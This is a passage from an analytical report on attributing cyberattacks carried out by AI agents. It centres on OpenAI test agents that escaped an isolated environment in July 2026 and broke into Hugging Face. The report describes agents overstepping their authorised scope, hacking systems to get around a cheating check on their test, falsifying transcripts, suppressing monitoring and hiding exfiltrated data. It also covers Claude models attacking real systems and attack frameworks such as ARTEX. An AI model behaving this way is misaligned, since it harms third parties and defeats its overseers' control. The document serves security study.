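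The median gap between commands fell from 23.9 seconds to 1.4 seconds when a person handed control to the agent. This helps attribution because an analyst can separate the two phases and look for personal habits only in the commands that a person typed. People also set the agents' objectives, such as attacking the payment system.

The agents' own commands were less useful for identifying anyone. The agents used familiar public tools and wrote new attack code as they went, which left no stable pattern to link an attack to a particular group. Unit 42 could tell that agents had done most of the work and roughly what people had wanted from them, but not who those people were.

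### Staging servers

An attacker's server can hold evidence that is missing from a victim's logs, and investigators still find such servers by ordinary methods. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes one such search. In June, analysts started from servers known to control TencShell, a malicious program that earlier researchers had tentatively linked to China. Those servers led them to an open directory containing victims' source code, attack scripts and logs.

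Other operators exposed even more. Panwar, of the security company CloudSEK, describes a server that published an operator's entire home folder. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes a single server from which one person attacked governments and companies. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* reports on the security company SOCRadar's investigation of an operator SOCRadar calls BabidiGhost. Unit 42 identified another operator by the aliases "knaithe" and "KnYuan".

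| Operator | What the exposed server revealed | What investigators concluded |
|---|---|---|
| exploit_agent's operator | A configuration file, scripts and victim data | Probably a Russian speaker |
| BabidiGhost | 1,801 orders to an agent over nine days | A French speaker with little technical skill |
| The operator in CloudSEK's case | Tools, methods, credentials and stolen data | A Chinese speaker who wanted money |
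| The operator in VULONE's case | 66 operations in 16 days, reaching 48 systems | One person linked to China |
| knaithe, or KnYuan | The full set of tools | A Chinese speaker |

In CloudSEK's case, the operator was attacking vulnerable systems across the internet while also running a targeted campaign against cryptocurrency companies. Analysts who compared the victims could easily have seen two unrelated attackers, but the home folder contained evidence of both campaigns, which tied them to one operator.

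ShieldCortex reports that in the case of knaithe, the agent itself exposed the operator's files by starting a file server in its home directory. Investigators have traditionally learned about attackers from the attackers' own mistakes, such as the Silk Road operator's request for help under a familiar username. When an agent makes the mistake, an open server may reveal little about its owner's competence. Investigators must also check who controls the machine, because attackers often work from servers they have taken over from somebody else.

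### Prompts and instruction files

BabidiGhost typed about 200 orders a day to the agent in plain language. These orders are a long sample of one person's writing and show how much that person understood. According to ThreatRoundup, the operator could not find the agent's output files, yet stole an insurer's customer database and the archives of 13 town halls. The victims would have had good reason to suspect a skilled attacker.

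The number of orders also shows that BabidiGhost was directing the agent closely. BOSSAI's operator, by contrast, told the agents not to bother him or her. Both relied on agents for technical work, but an investigator would expect BabidiGhost's choices to account for more of what happened to the victims.

Investigators can sometimes obtain prompts without the provider's help or an open server. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompt logs that Cisco's Talos research team collected from attackers' computers. The attackers had used ordinary coding tools, including Claude Code and Cursor.

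Some malware contains the prompts it sends to a language model. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, disclosed one such program in July 2025 under the name LAMEHUG and linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group. Google later described the same malware as PROMPTSTEAL. The program sends prewritten prompts to a Qwen model hosted by Hugging Face, asking for commands to gather information about the victim's computer and copy documents. It then runs the commands it receives. Because its steps are fixed in advance, the program is not an agent.

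The model may return slightly different commands each time, but the prompts stay the same, so defenders can search files for them. Investigators can also learn from the prompts what the attacker wanted to collect, even if the malware never ran. But the prompts are a poor guide to nationality. Those in PROMPTSTEAL are in English, although CERT-UA linked the malware to a Russian group.

### API keys

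PROMPTSTEAL also had to carry API keys, because it contacted the model from the victim's computer. An investigator who finds a key can ask the provider whose account it belongs to and what else that account has done. The provider can also revoke the key, which cuts off model access for every copy of the malware that depends on it. Two programs containing the same private key probably have a common source.

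The account holder may be another victim, as in the ShinyHunters case. Google thought PROMPTSTEAL's keys were probably stolen. Unit 42 warns that attackers can also take over an organisation's AI services after breaking in, hide their requests among the normal ones and leave the victim to pay. A key is therefore better evidence that two attacks are connected than of who carried them out.

Operators who run models locally may leave no keys. BOSSAI's operator used commercial models mainly to build infrastructure and carried out the attacks with local ones. The commercial providers could have recorded that work and the requests their models refused, but not the successful break-ins that followed. exploit_agent used both kinds of model, so its keys would also lead investigators to only part of the operation.

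### Agent logs and memory

Agent frameworks save records so that an agent can resume a long job or pass it to another agent. The records may include session histories, task lists and notes about each target. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes five workspaces from one campaign, one of which held records from Claude, Qwen and a framework called SecFlow alongside files about the targets. SecFlow turned short objectives into tasks for agents, but the break-ins depended on conventional scripts, leaked credentials and public attack code.

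Records like these can link an order to the actions that followed and help separate the operator's decisions from the agents'. They may also contain mistakes. Acronis saw BOSSAI's agents fail, invent results and send their operator more information than one person could handle. As in the GTG-1002 case, an agent's report of a successful theft does not prove that the theft happened.

Victims sometimes have a fragment of these records without knowing it. In more than half of the Unit 42 campaigns, the scripts that agents ran contained step-by-step notes on what they were doing and why. The notes' verbose style is also a clue that an AI wrote them. Such notes may mention an objective that the operator set, but they are unlikely to name the operator, because the agent doesn't need a name to do its work.

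### The choice of targets

People chose GTG-1002's targets, so investigators could treat the targets as evidence of what its operators wanted. That inference is riskier when agents choose the targets. BOSSAI's agents passed over a Honduran military base because they judged it out of scope, although Acronis thought it a potentially lucrative target. An analyst who concluded from this that the operator had no interest in armies would have been mistaken.

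The choice of targets can still be evidence against an attribution. One server in the SecFlow campaign was used to compromise a local government in Fengtai, China. A Chinese-speaking operator who breaks into a Chinese government office is not an obvious candidate for Chinese state sponsorship, even if the other victims are foreign governments.

The best evidence of who chose a target is a surviving instruction to attack it. When a person tells an agent to go after a payment system, as in the Unit 42 campaigns, the person clearly chose the target. If only a list of the systems an agent reached survives, it may largely reflect which ones were easy to enter.

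### When unrelated attackers share a framework

Many attackers download frameworks instead of writing their own. The frameworks they download were made for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays specialists to try to break into its systems. Markovic lists five that attackers have used: ARTEX, CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and HexStrike AI. The attackers include criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups.

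ARTEX spread faster than the other frameworks. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says that a developer called "Autumn-27" released it in July 2026. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX divides the work among agents that can run on many models. By August, various attackers were using it, including both criminals and states, according to Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (2026). The developer denied responsibility for users' crimes and removed the code in October, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained available.

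Removing the code did little to slow ARTEX's spread. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared after the developer withdrew the code. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the figure is not a count of attackers. Still, with so many panels online, an investigator learns little from the fact that an attacker used ARTEX.

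Investigators have long dealt with shared tools such as Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for simulating attacks that both criminals and spies use. But a person using Cobalt Strike still decides what to do next, and those decisions can reveal habits. An agent framework makes many of those decisions itself, so unrelated operators may share ways of working as well as software. If they do, even behaviour at the top of Bianco's pyramid is no longer rare. Researchers have also measured this convergence in an experiment.

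Two campaigns in the FBI's report used ARTEX, but that alone is no reason to suspect that the same people ran both. In one, attackers stole information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, attackers compromised customers of a cloud backup service and gained access to the accounts of more than 2,250 other organisations.

Google saw an attacker use CAIRN against the American aerospace sector. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes attacks with the same framework. The similar targets make a single espionage group more plausible, but investigators would need something rarer than a shared framework to connect the cases, such as a shared server, a private key or identical instructions.

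Shared frameworks can also give a false impression of nationality. Greig notes that ARTEX's developer has been identified as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer, and the FBI found that attackers using ARTEX most often chose models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Neither fact shows that an attacker using ARTEX is Chinese. The FBI attributes DeepSeek's popularity to its capabilities, low cost and lack of observable safeguards when users present an attack as a penetration test, qualities that would appeal to criminals anywhere.

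An operator's additions to a framework are better evidence than the framework itself. One attacker scanned organisations across Asia with a customised platform built on PentAGI, and BOSSAI's operator arranged open-source testing tools into a particular network of agents. If investigators found the same unusual modifications in two places, they would have reason to connect the two, but they would still have to rule out that one operator had copied or bought the other's version.

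### Noisy tools or careless operators

Google's analysts write that attackers using these frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". The agents are easier to detect because they produce a lot of network traffic and leave distinctive code behind. The Unit 42 campaigns support this. One agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, and in every campaign the agents organised their commands under conspicuous headings.

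Many of the traces identify the framework but not its user. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) advises defenders to look for the word "artex" in file names and in the user agent, the name a program sends when it contacts a website. It also warns that attackers may change or forge user agents. An attacker using the ARTEX framework could remove the word to avoid notice, and someone who had never used ARTEX could add it.

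Most of the detailed cases come from operators who left a server open, so they are weak evidence about operators who did not. The Unit 42 campaigns are better evidence because they did not depend on such a mistake. But analysts recognise agents partly by their speed and verbose scripts, so an agent that worked slowly and left few comments might have passed for a person and not been counted. The headings could therefore be common to all agents, or only to those that investigators can recognise.

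Google's finding therefore holds for the attacks that investigators have caught, but nobody knows what share of all agent attacks those are. Some of the noise comes from the speed that makes agents attractive, so an operator would have to give up some of that speed to be quieter. Better tools could leave out other traces, such as explanatory comments. Google expects the attacks to become stealthier as the frameworks and models improve.

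Groups with more resources may also stop using public frameworks. Google found evidence that one group linked to China was building its own, probably for espionage. Such a framework would lack the familiar markers of ARTEX or CAIRN, and its first victims might not recognise it. But if only one group used it, finding traces of it at a second victim would be much stronger evidence of who was responsible than finding another copy of ARTEX.

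## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, an attack no person ordered

The operators of BOSSAI and exploit_agent deliberately directed their agents to attack other people's systems. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software when the agents escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the internet, apparently to look for the solutions to the test.

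For about a week, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had targeted it but could not tell whose agent it was. During that time, OpenAI had records of the agents' activity but did not know that they had attacked Hugging Face.

### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

Hugging Face cut off the intruder on Monday 13 July, after its security software, which uses a language model to sort alerts, connected several separate signals. The connection came late. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that several security tools had produced warnings during the attack, but nothing combined them at the time. Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

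Three days later, Hugging Face made the attack public in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The attacker had uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on a dataset-processing server. The attacker had then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters, groups of machines that run the company's services. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement and was working with outside forensic specialists.

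The disclosure described the attacker as "an autonomous agent framework" that appeared to use a security research harness, a program that lets a model operate security tools. Hugging Face named no operator and said it did not know which model was used. It thought the model might have been a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or an open-weight one without restrictions. In fact, a developer was running its own models with some safeguards switched off, a possibility Hugging Face had not listed.

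The clue about the research harness was accurate, but it could easily have misled investigators because criminals and spies also use security-testing frameworks, as the spread of ARTEX shows. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could still identify the attacker only as an AI agent.

### Why Hugging Face called the attacker an AI agent

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, spread over roughly 108 hours, an average of fewer than three a minute. On the busiest day the rate was just over five a minute. This volume shows persistence, but it does not show that a language model chose the steps, because an ordinary script could go much faster and a few people working in shifts might keep up.

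The techniques also do not show that an AI agent carried out the attack. Elastic, a security software company, matched the stages of the attack to kinds of behaviour that its detection rules already covered. Hugging Face accepted that a capable person could have found and exploited the same flaws.

The pattern of failures is better evidence. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes passages from the company's later account in which most of the attacker's actions achieved nothing. When one channel closed, the attacker switched to another, and it repeatedly returned to earlier leads. It worked from short-lived computing environments that each started empty, and it rebuilt its tools in every new one. A simple script would have repeated the same steps and kept failing. A person could have adapted, but would probably not have rebuilt everything so often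 or pursued so many dead ends.

Hugging Face published these details on 27 July, after OpenAI had come forward, so hindsight may have influenced the description. But its 16 July disclosure had already mentioned the short-lived environments, and control channels that moved by themselves between public services. Hugging Face had therefore judged that the attacker was an AI agent before OpenAI came forward, and OpenAI's records confirmed it. Investigators who reach this conclusion can rarely check it against such records.

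The same evidence could not show that nobody had ordered the attack. If a criminal had given an agent a goal on Friday and left it running over the weekend, the traces might have looked much the same. Hugging Face's first disclosure refers to "decoy activity", which suggests that the attacker meant some of the activity to mislead. The later account describes thousands of failed attempts, which an agent can produce without trying to deceive anyone.

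### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI, which operated the attacking agents, learned of the breach from Hugging Face's public disclosure. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to its August incident report.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and began stopping the test runs that day. They saw no connection with Hugging Face. However, the agents had been keeping tools and stolen material in somebody else's account at an outside service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". OpenAI staff found credentials for Hugging Face among the files the company preserved from this account.

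On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realised what had happened. His timeline draws on a talk that OpenAI's staff gave in August at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI's report more cautiously treats the matching credentials as a sign that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then supplied two further matches from its own evidence: the same account at Organization 1, and the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server that supplied software packages to the agents.

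The two companies made the connection by comparing stolen secrets and infrastructure, and did not need to compare habits or techniques. Private credentials are rare enough to link two cases, but an outsider who had broken into both companies could have left the same three matches. OpenAI could rule out that explanation because it had records of the test runs in which its agents had collected the credentials. It publicly acknowledged the link on 21 July.

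OpenAI had missed earlier chances to notice what its agents were doing. On 27 June, staff investigated suspicious scanning inside the research network and linked it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator access to an internal server. They took the server offline, made changes and allowed the cybersecurity tests to resume on 7 July. The agents reached the internet on 8 July.

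In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic caught the attackers by watching how customers used its models. OpenAI's test ran without the safeguards and automatic reviews that the company applies to its products. OpenAI believes the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A provider can therefore identify an operator quickly from its records only if it also examines the records of its own experiments.

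### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, in which the company groups about 17,600 recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters of related actions. The recovered actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

Most victims could not have produced such a record, because it depended on logs from outside the victim's network. The agents had taken over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running on Modal's machines, and used it as a base for the whole campaign. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from this base. They matched the logged actions to commands the agents had run and answers they had submitted to the test, then compared the results with Hugging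 Face's own records from its dataset-processing servers and its API.

Hugging Face's internal logs alone would have covered much less. According to noze's daily figures, nearly 5,000 of the recovered actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents broke into the company's internal systems. On those days the agents were setting up their base and control channels and looking for a way in.

The agents had also disguised much of the data they moved by splitting it into pieces, scrambling the pieces with a key and compressing them. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found some of the stolen secrets, and investigators recovered four times as many from the same logs once they had reproduced the key.

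Investigators used AI because there was too much material to reconstruct the attack by hand. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the work involved submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The models were Claude Opus and Claude Fable, according to noze. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and analysed the main log in hours rather than days. Running the model locally also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

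The refusals caused a problem for attribution, because a victim may need a model to understand the evidence on its own machines. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before an attack.

The reconstruction is detailed but incomplete, because Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover. Its summary also refers to "the agent", but many agents were involved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a joint project of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, puts the number at about 1,200. A victim would have struggled to count the agents, since many of them could work through the same base.

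HiddenLayer, an AI security company, considers OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts thorough but notes that both are reconstructions. They differ in places. In noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents were running commands with full control of the Modal customer's application from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's table of events dates the first confirmed full control to 11:34 UTC, more than seven hours later. The companies may have recovered different logs. The discrepancy would matter to anyone trying to establish when OpenAI could first have intervened, but it does not cast doubt on who was responsible.

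### Where an ordinary profile would have led

If OpenAI had never compared its findings with Hugging Face's, an investigator would probably have started with the machine that the commands came from, which would have led to Modal's customer. The agents had taken over that customer's application through an unsecured public endpoint, an address that outsiders could reach. Modal also had reason to worry about blame. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face updated its account in late July to clarify that the attackers had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure.

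The agents had also broken into four accounts on four public services and found Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed on the internet. These accounts would have been just as misleading because, like the API keys that ShinyHunters' affiliates stole, each led to its owner rather than to whoever was using it.

The agents never set up a server of their own, so they left no registration data of the kind that helped CrowdStrike trace the handle "cpyy". They sent commands and results through sites where people paste text, more than a hundred single-use addresses at a service for inspecting web requests, and public datasets on Hugging Face itself. Defenders can't easily block such services because millions of people use them legitimately.

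The behaviour would have invited plausible but wrong conclusions:

| Evidence | What an ordinary profile would suggest | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The commands came from an application on Modal | The application's owner was involved | The agents had hijacked the application |
| The attacker controlled its tools through public services | A careful group was hiding its infrastructure | The agents used services that they could reach |
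| The busiest day was Saturday 11 July | The attacker waited until few staff were at work | The test runs continued through the weekend |
| The attacker copied four private code repositories | A spy or a competitor wanted the company's technology | The agents were exploring systems during a test |
| The attacker gained write access to source code | Someone planned to tamper with Hugging Face's software | The agents made a test change but did not release it |

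Hugging Face reported no ransom demand and did not link the attack to a known group. Because the attacker had also used previously unknown software flaws and taken source code, many analysts would have considered espionage. Schneier, an American security expert, thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. A government would then have faced strong pressure to assign blame without any better technical evidence.

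The only customer content the agents accessed was in five datasets apparently linked to ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related test. Few criminals or intelligence services would have any use for the solutions to tests of AI models, so an investigator who noticed this access among thousands of other actions could reasonably have suspected somebody who was building or testing such models. The investigator could still have inferred a motive from the target, but that motive came from the agents' task, and nobody at OpenAI had chosen the target.

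### Whether Hugging Face could have reached OpenAI alone

Hugging Face's evidence already contained the hostname of an OpenAI server, but it is unclear whether Hugging Face recognised the name as OpenAI's before 20 July. If it had, its investigators would have had an obvious company to call. They could also have combined the hostname with the stolen test datasets and the signs of a security-research harness, which also fitted an AI developer.

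The hostname would have been a lead rather than proof. Attackers who break into several companies often leave traces of one victim at another, so it might equally have meant that someone had attacked OpenAI first. An attacker could also have planted it. To tell which explanation was right, Hugging Face would have needed to know what was running on OpenAI's systems during the attack.

Police might also have traced the agents through the public services that carried their messages. The services may have kept the network addresses of the machines that used them, and a court could order the services to hand over these records. Some of the addresses might have led to OpenAI. This would probably have taken much longer than a week, and would still not have shown whether OpenAI was the operator or a victim.

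Identifying the model from its behaviour would have been even harder. Most of the activity came from a research model that only a few OpenAI staff could use, so outsiders had no samples of its behaviour to compare with the attack. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to the public in a version with stronger safeguards. If investigators had recognised that model, they might have spent their time looking for one of OpenAI's customers.

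SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes OpenAI's 21 July statement as filling in the part that Hugging Face could not. That is a fair description of what happened, though Hugging Face could perhaps have identified OpenAI as a suspect. Only OpenAI's records could establish that its tests were the source of the attack.

### The activity in May

After OpenAI acknowledged its role, outside researchers had a known example of how its agents behaved, which Hugging Face had lacked in July. They used it to look for other attacks.

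In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face two months before the main intrusion. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Claims Journal, reports that the agents compromised two users' accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, starting on 13 May. Wiedermann-Moeller and other researchers thought the files looked like an attempt to map or test the company's network. They found no evidence that the probing had led to a breach.

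Two outside experts supported the attribution. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, found that the hijacked accounts and the probing matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee". Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, agreed. This resemblance alone would be modest evidence, because many attackers hijack accounts and probe a target before trying to break in.

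OpenAI's own statements strengthen the case. Its August report had already described an agent that used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential on 13 May to look for a missing file from a protein database. After Wiedermann-Moeller's discovery, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had disclosed the 13 May incident and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity he had flagged.

The researchers' findings still went further than the report. OpenAI's table of events dates the first confirmed case of agents writing a file to an outside platform to 26 May. If Wiedermann-Moeller is right about the files sent on 13 May, agents were doing this 13 days earlier. A provider can be confident that the agents were its own and still have an incomplete record of what they did.

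Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence that the May probing was part of the July intrusion. In Diamond Model terms, the two episodes have the same operator but belong to separate activity threads. Treating them as one campaign would imply that the attacker spent two months preparing, and there is no sign of such a plan.

Wiedermann-Moeller believes that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had noticed the probing in May. OpenAI has accepted that some early signals should have led to a faster response. But staff noticed more serious activity in late June and early July, and the tests still went ahead, so an earlier warning might not have stopped them either.

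Outsiders have also identified OpenAI's agents before the company did. According to two people interviewed by Reuters, OpenAI's staff learned that its AI was behind malicious activity at RubyGems, a public library of software packages, only after the Nightingale Collective had found it. This weakens the idea that a provider will always know first. Researchers could recognise the agents because they already had a confirmed case to compare them with, whereas Hugging Face was the first victim to describe them publicly.

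### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

OpenAI has admitted that its agents attacked Hugging Face, so American officials have not had to prove who the operator was and have instead argued about what it should answer for. On 3 August, 15 states demanded an explanation from the company, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama followed with a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced on 24 August.

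Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, a program that a student released as an experiment in 1988 and that spread through much of the early internet. A court convicted the student, Morris. A commenter on Schneier's post pointed out an important difference between the cases. Prosecutors could prove that Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI maintains that it did not intend its agents' actions, so its conduct looks more like recklessness.

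California brought a civil case that does not depend on finding someone who wanted the attack. On 16 November, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two main allegations. The state claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which endangered the public, and that the company's promises about safety and security were deceptive.

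Under California law, a public nuisance is broadly a harmful condition that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. He wants the court to order the company to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he considers dangerous.

The state holds OpenAI, the developer, responsible, rather than the agents or the individual employees who ran the test. That choice is simpler here than in most cases because OpenAI made the models, set up the tests and operated the agents. Other people's mistakes helped the agents, including the exposed credentials, the unsecured application on Modal and weaknesses at Hugging Face, but the lawsuit targets OpenAI.

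The case will depend largely on what OpenAI could have expected. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the attorney general considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. He can cite the company's own report that staff had linked suspicious activity to the same test in June and had dealt with a compromised server only days before the breach. OpenAI can reply that it investigated each warning and changed its systems, and that the agents later used a previously unknown flaw.

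Bonta also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI could not have taken this as a warning before July, but it may help the state argue that the danger continues and that a court order is necessary. Agents that can disable monitoring also make attribution harder, because investigators depend on the same kind of monitoring to work out which agent did what.

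OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, stronger safeguards, and a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. Other laboratories have disclosed similar incidents, but whether this helps OpenAI's defence may depend on when laboratories recognised the danger. If it was common knowledge before July, OpenAI had more reason to prepare for it, whereas recognition only after the attack would weaken the argument that OpenAI should have foreseen it.

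The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency and argues that the true extent of its violations is therefore unknown. The May activity supports his concern about gaps in the public record. Yet OpenAI supplied much of the evidence against itself when it linked its tests to the breach and published a detailed report. Other companies may be less willing to disclose as much if they expect what they publish to become evidence in court.

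When California filed its case in mid-November, OpenAI had responded only through its spokesperson, and no court had decided whether the company was legally responsible for what its agents did.

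## Inferring intent from a model's own records

Analysts usually infer an attacker's intent from the targets, the timing, what the attacker took and who stands to benefit. In the fictional pump maker example, these clues suggested a salaried team that wanted one naval design. The inference works because the analyst can imagine why a person would want the design.

Inferring intent from an attacker's activity works badly for an agent that breaks into a company to score well on a test. The attack on Hugging Face slowed early on Sunday 12 July because many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 UTC. Greenblatt, who investigated the agents' behaviour with two researchers from METR, thinks an outside process probably shut them down. An analyst might instead have concluded that the attacker had found what it wanted or feared discovery.

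Asking who benefited would not have helped either. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers that the test required, but in their reasoning they referred to a second check, which would examine the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how to get past that check. OpenAI was not running one, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Nobody stood to gain from the break-in, and a victim would have had little chance of guessing why the agents did it.

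In two investigations published in August and September 2026, investigators inferred intent from the agents' own records, which victims rarely see.

### What the OpenAI agents were looking for

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days in July and August working at OpenAI's offices with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR. OpenAI had asked for the 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It answers seven agreed questions, including what instructions the agents received, how their reasoning developed and whether they hid what they did. OpenAI chose the period it covers, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records date from the last week of that period. The company could also remove confidential material before publication. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free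 access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators' main records were about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised inside an internal store of software packages. The transcripts included each agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. By matching messages to transcripts, they could compare the reasons in an agent's chain of thought with what it told other agents and what it then did.

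Each agent had to exploit one specified flaw in a particular program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Some of these tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board.

Greenblatt and colleagues used a language model to go through the transcripts of 100 agents and list each agent's reasons for joining the attack. An agent could have several reasons. All 100 agents joined during the hour with the most new arrivals.

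| Reason in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer (the program that marks the test), or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

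The language model judged that about 60 agents were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators had no time to check this sorting closely. In its own report, OpenAI explains the behavior more simply, as cheating by looking for solutions, which training had sometimes rewarded. The two accounts overlap, because an agent that searched for other agents' attempts could have wanted an answer or clues about the scorer. The difference would still matter to a defender, because an agent looking for an answer might stop once it had one, while an agent trying to understand the scorer might search any system that could be connected to it.

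One coordinating agent did send others to look for such a connection. It reasoned that Hugging Face might host the programs that the agents had to attack, in which case they might be able to substitute easier versions. It seemed to lose interest when the others found no link. Some agents joined because another agent had given them a job, and one refused to take part, describing the activity as malicious. About 700 agents joined the attack, so any single statement of what "the attacker" wanted would be wrong about some of them.

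The transcripts also contain clear signs that the agents recognised the limits of their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another noted that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". If a person had left such notes, a prosecutor would use them as evidence of knowledge. Doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One asked the others whether to email a researcher for access to a dataset, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). But the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

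The analysis does not cover how training produced this behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or what they did inside OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The investigators could not question the research model that drove the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They estimate that their final records covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Their earlier set, about 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI, covered roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack. They discovered that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts only when they had the larger set. A provider's choice of records can therefore change the findings even if the provider is not trying to hide anything.

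### Anthropic's four incidents

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), by Anthropic, examines four cases in which Claude models entered real systems during security tests. The instructions described an exercise against a fictional target with no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. The tests came from an outside company, which Anthropic named as Irregular in its first account on 30 July.

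| Model | What it did to real systems | How its reasoning described them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and used credentials that one recipient leaked | Simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into a system near its target on the network, then stopped | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a company's user records and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
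| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's details | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic studied the Opus 4.6 case less closely because it found the case later and the model was older. The assessment leaves out a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in that test.

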